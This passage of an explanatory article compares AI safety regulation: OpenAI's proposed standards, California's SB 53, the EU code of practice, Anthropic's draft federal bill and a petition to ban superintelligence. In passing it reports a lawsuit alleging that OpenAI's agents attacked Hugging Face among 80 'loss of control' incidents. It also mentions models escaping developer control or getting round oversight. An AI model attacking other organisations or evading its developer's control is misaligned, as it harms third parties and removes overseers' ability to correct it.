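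They would measure ability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower is better. If a model gives the words that actually come next an average probability (geometric mean) of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* says that OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

Perplexity would make a poor legal limit by itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity even if one, trained to reason for hours, was far better at breaking into networks. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its private code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την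 υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

InfoCom also reports that OpenAI's text leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. This is the main difference from Amodei's proposal. An earlier OpenAI plan for international standards was similar. Under that plan, nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. But its standards would not automatically create licences, compulsory reviews before release or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

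OpenAI argues for common standards because cautious companies now fall behind others, as it did when it paused in September. That is a good reason to want rules that bind everyone. But Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI as admitting that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Unless someone independent makes that judgment, each developer could decide that its own safeguards are sufficient and that its rivals' are not.

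### What the laws require

California's SB 53 mostly requires large developers to disclose what they are doing. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report serious incidents, as well as review their safeguards. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary but more demanding. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's duties for makers of the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, with a margin of safety, and to proceed only if the risks meet them.

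Anthropic's draft federal bill, which it has shared privately with members of Congress, combines disclosure requirements with a government power to block models. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the American law firm Baker Botts, says that the government could block a model's release or use only if the danger was foreseeable and near, and the possible harm was on the scale California uses to define catastrophic risk, which is over 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

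| | Does the evidence demanded rise with the stakes? | Who judges it? | What happens if it is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Hardly. Larger developers have more duties, but the law doesn't say how strong their evidence must be | The developer, under its own framework | The state can seek fines for breaches, but no official has to approve the model |
| EU code of practice | Yes. Greater risks call for closer scrutiny | The developer, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office | A company that has signed should not proceed until the risk is acceptable, and the Commission can restrict a model under the Act |
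| Anthropic's draft bill | Only in part. The power to block begins at a fixed level of harm | A federal judge in Washington, at the request of the Commerce Department | The model stays in use |

These differences matter most when the evidence is mixed. Suppose the earlier model's 20 per cent chance of being able to help a beginner applied to a biological weapon. In California, its developer could release it after describing the risk honestly. A company that had signed the European code would have to compare the risk with its own criteria and hold the model back if it exceeded them. Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the danger was foreseeable and near, and might fail if the evidence left the question open. But a risk need not be certain, so a judge could decide that a 20 per cent chance of mass death was enough. The bill's effect would depend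 heavily on how courts interpreted its wording.

The draft would give the government evidence from registered outside evaluators, who would review each developer regularly and have to report an imminent risk of the listed kinds within 72 hours. But if they weren't sure a risk was imminent, the department might not hear about it until later. The bill would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

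Amodei's November principles are stricter, because the authorities could stop a company that had not put in place the safeguards required for its model's abilities, without having to show that a catastrophe was near. He also wrote that federal law should be a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas, whereas Baker Botts says the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The draft is early, and Anthropic may bring it into line with the essay.

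Neither the Californian nor the European rules fully cover models that a company keeps for itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows both sets of rules, applies to its released models, but to internal ones only in some cases, where a model might get round the company's oversight. Sellitto said that leading laboratories' internal models are sometimes weeks or months ahead of those the public knows about, and may be the most dangerous.

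Governments can also take companies to court, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general said that the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can make a company more careful next time, but it applies the most permissive standard, since the state acts only after harm or misconduct has happened.

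### Waiting for scientific consensus

The strictest standard comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible.

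The statement sets the highest standard of evidence because it concerns systems that would outperform people at nearly every mental task. A safety case accepted only by the developer's own staff would not meet it. If the consensus never formed, the ban would stay. Because the statement is a petition, it doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agreed, or how governments would detect a company approaching superintelligence in small steps.

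Agreement among most scientists might also hide a serious risk. Suppose nine of ten specialists thought a system had no chance of causing extinction, and the tenth put the chance at 5 per cent. Many people would call that a broad consensus, but someone who trusted all ten equally would put the risk at 0.5 per cent, five times the 0.1 per cent threshold used in earlier examples. A government applying the statement would still have to ask how bad it would be if the minority were right.

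Critics can object that the ban would prevent researchers from getting the evidence needed to lift it. If Bostrom is right that researchers will learn fastest from the finished system, a ban on building it leaves them with only theory and weaker models. The signatories could answer that researchers should therefore develop better theory first, as physicists did before switching on their colliders. Researchers could also study every system below the limit, including many that are more capable than today's.

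The condition about public support has no equivalent in a safety case. A developer might convince every scientist that people could control a superintelligent system, and the public might still refuse to have one built because they didn't trust whoever would control it.
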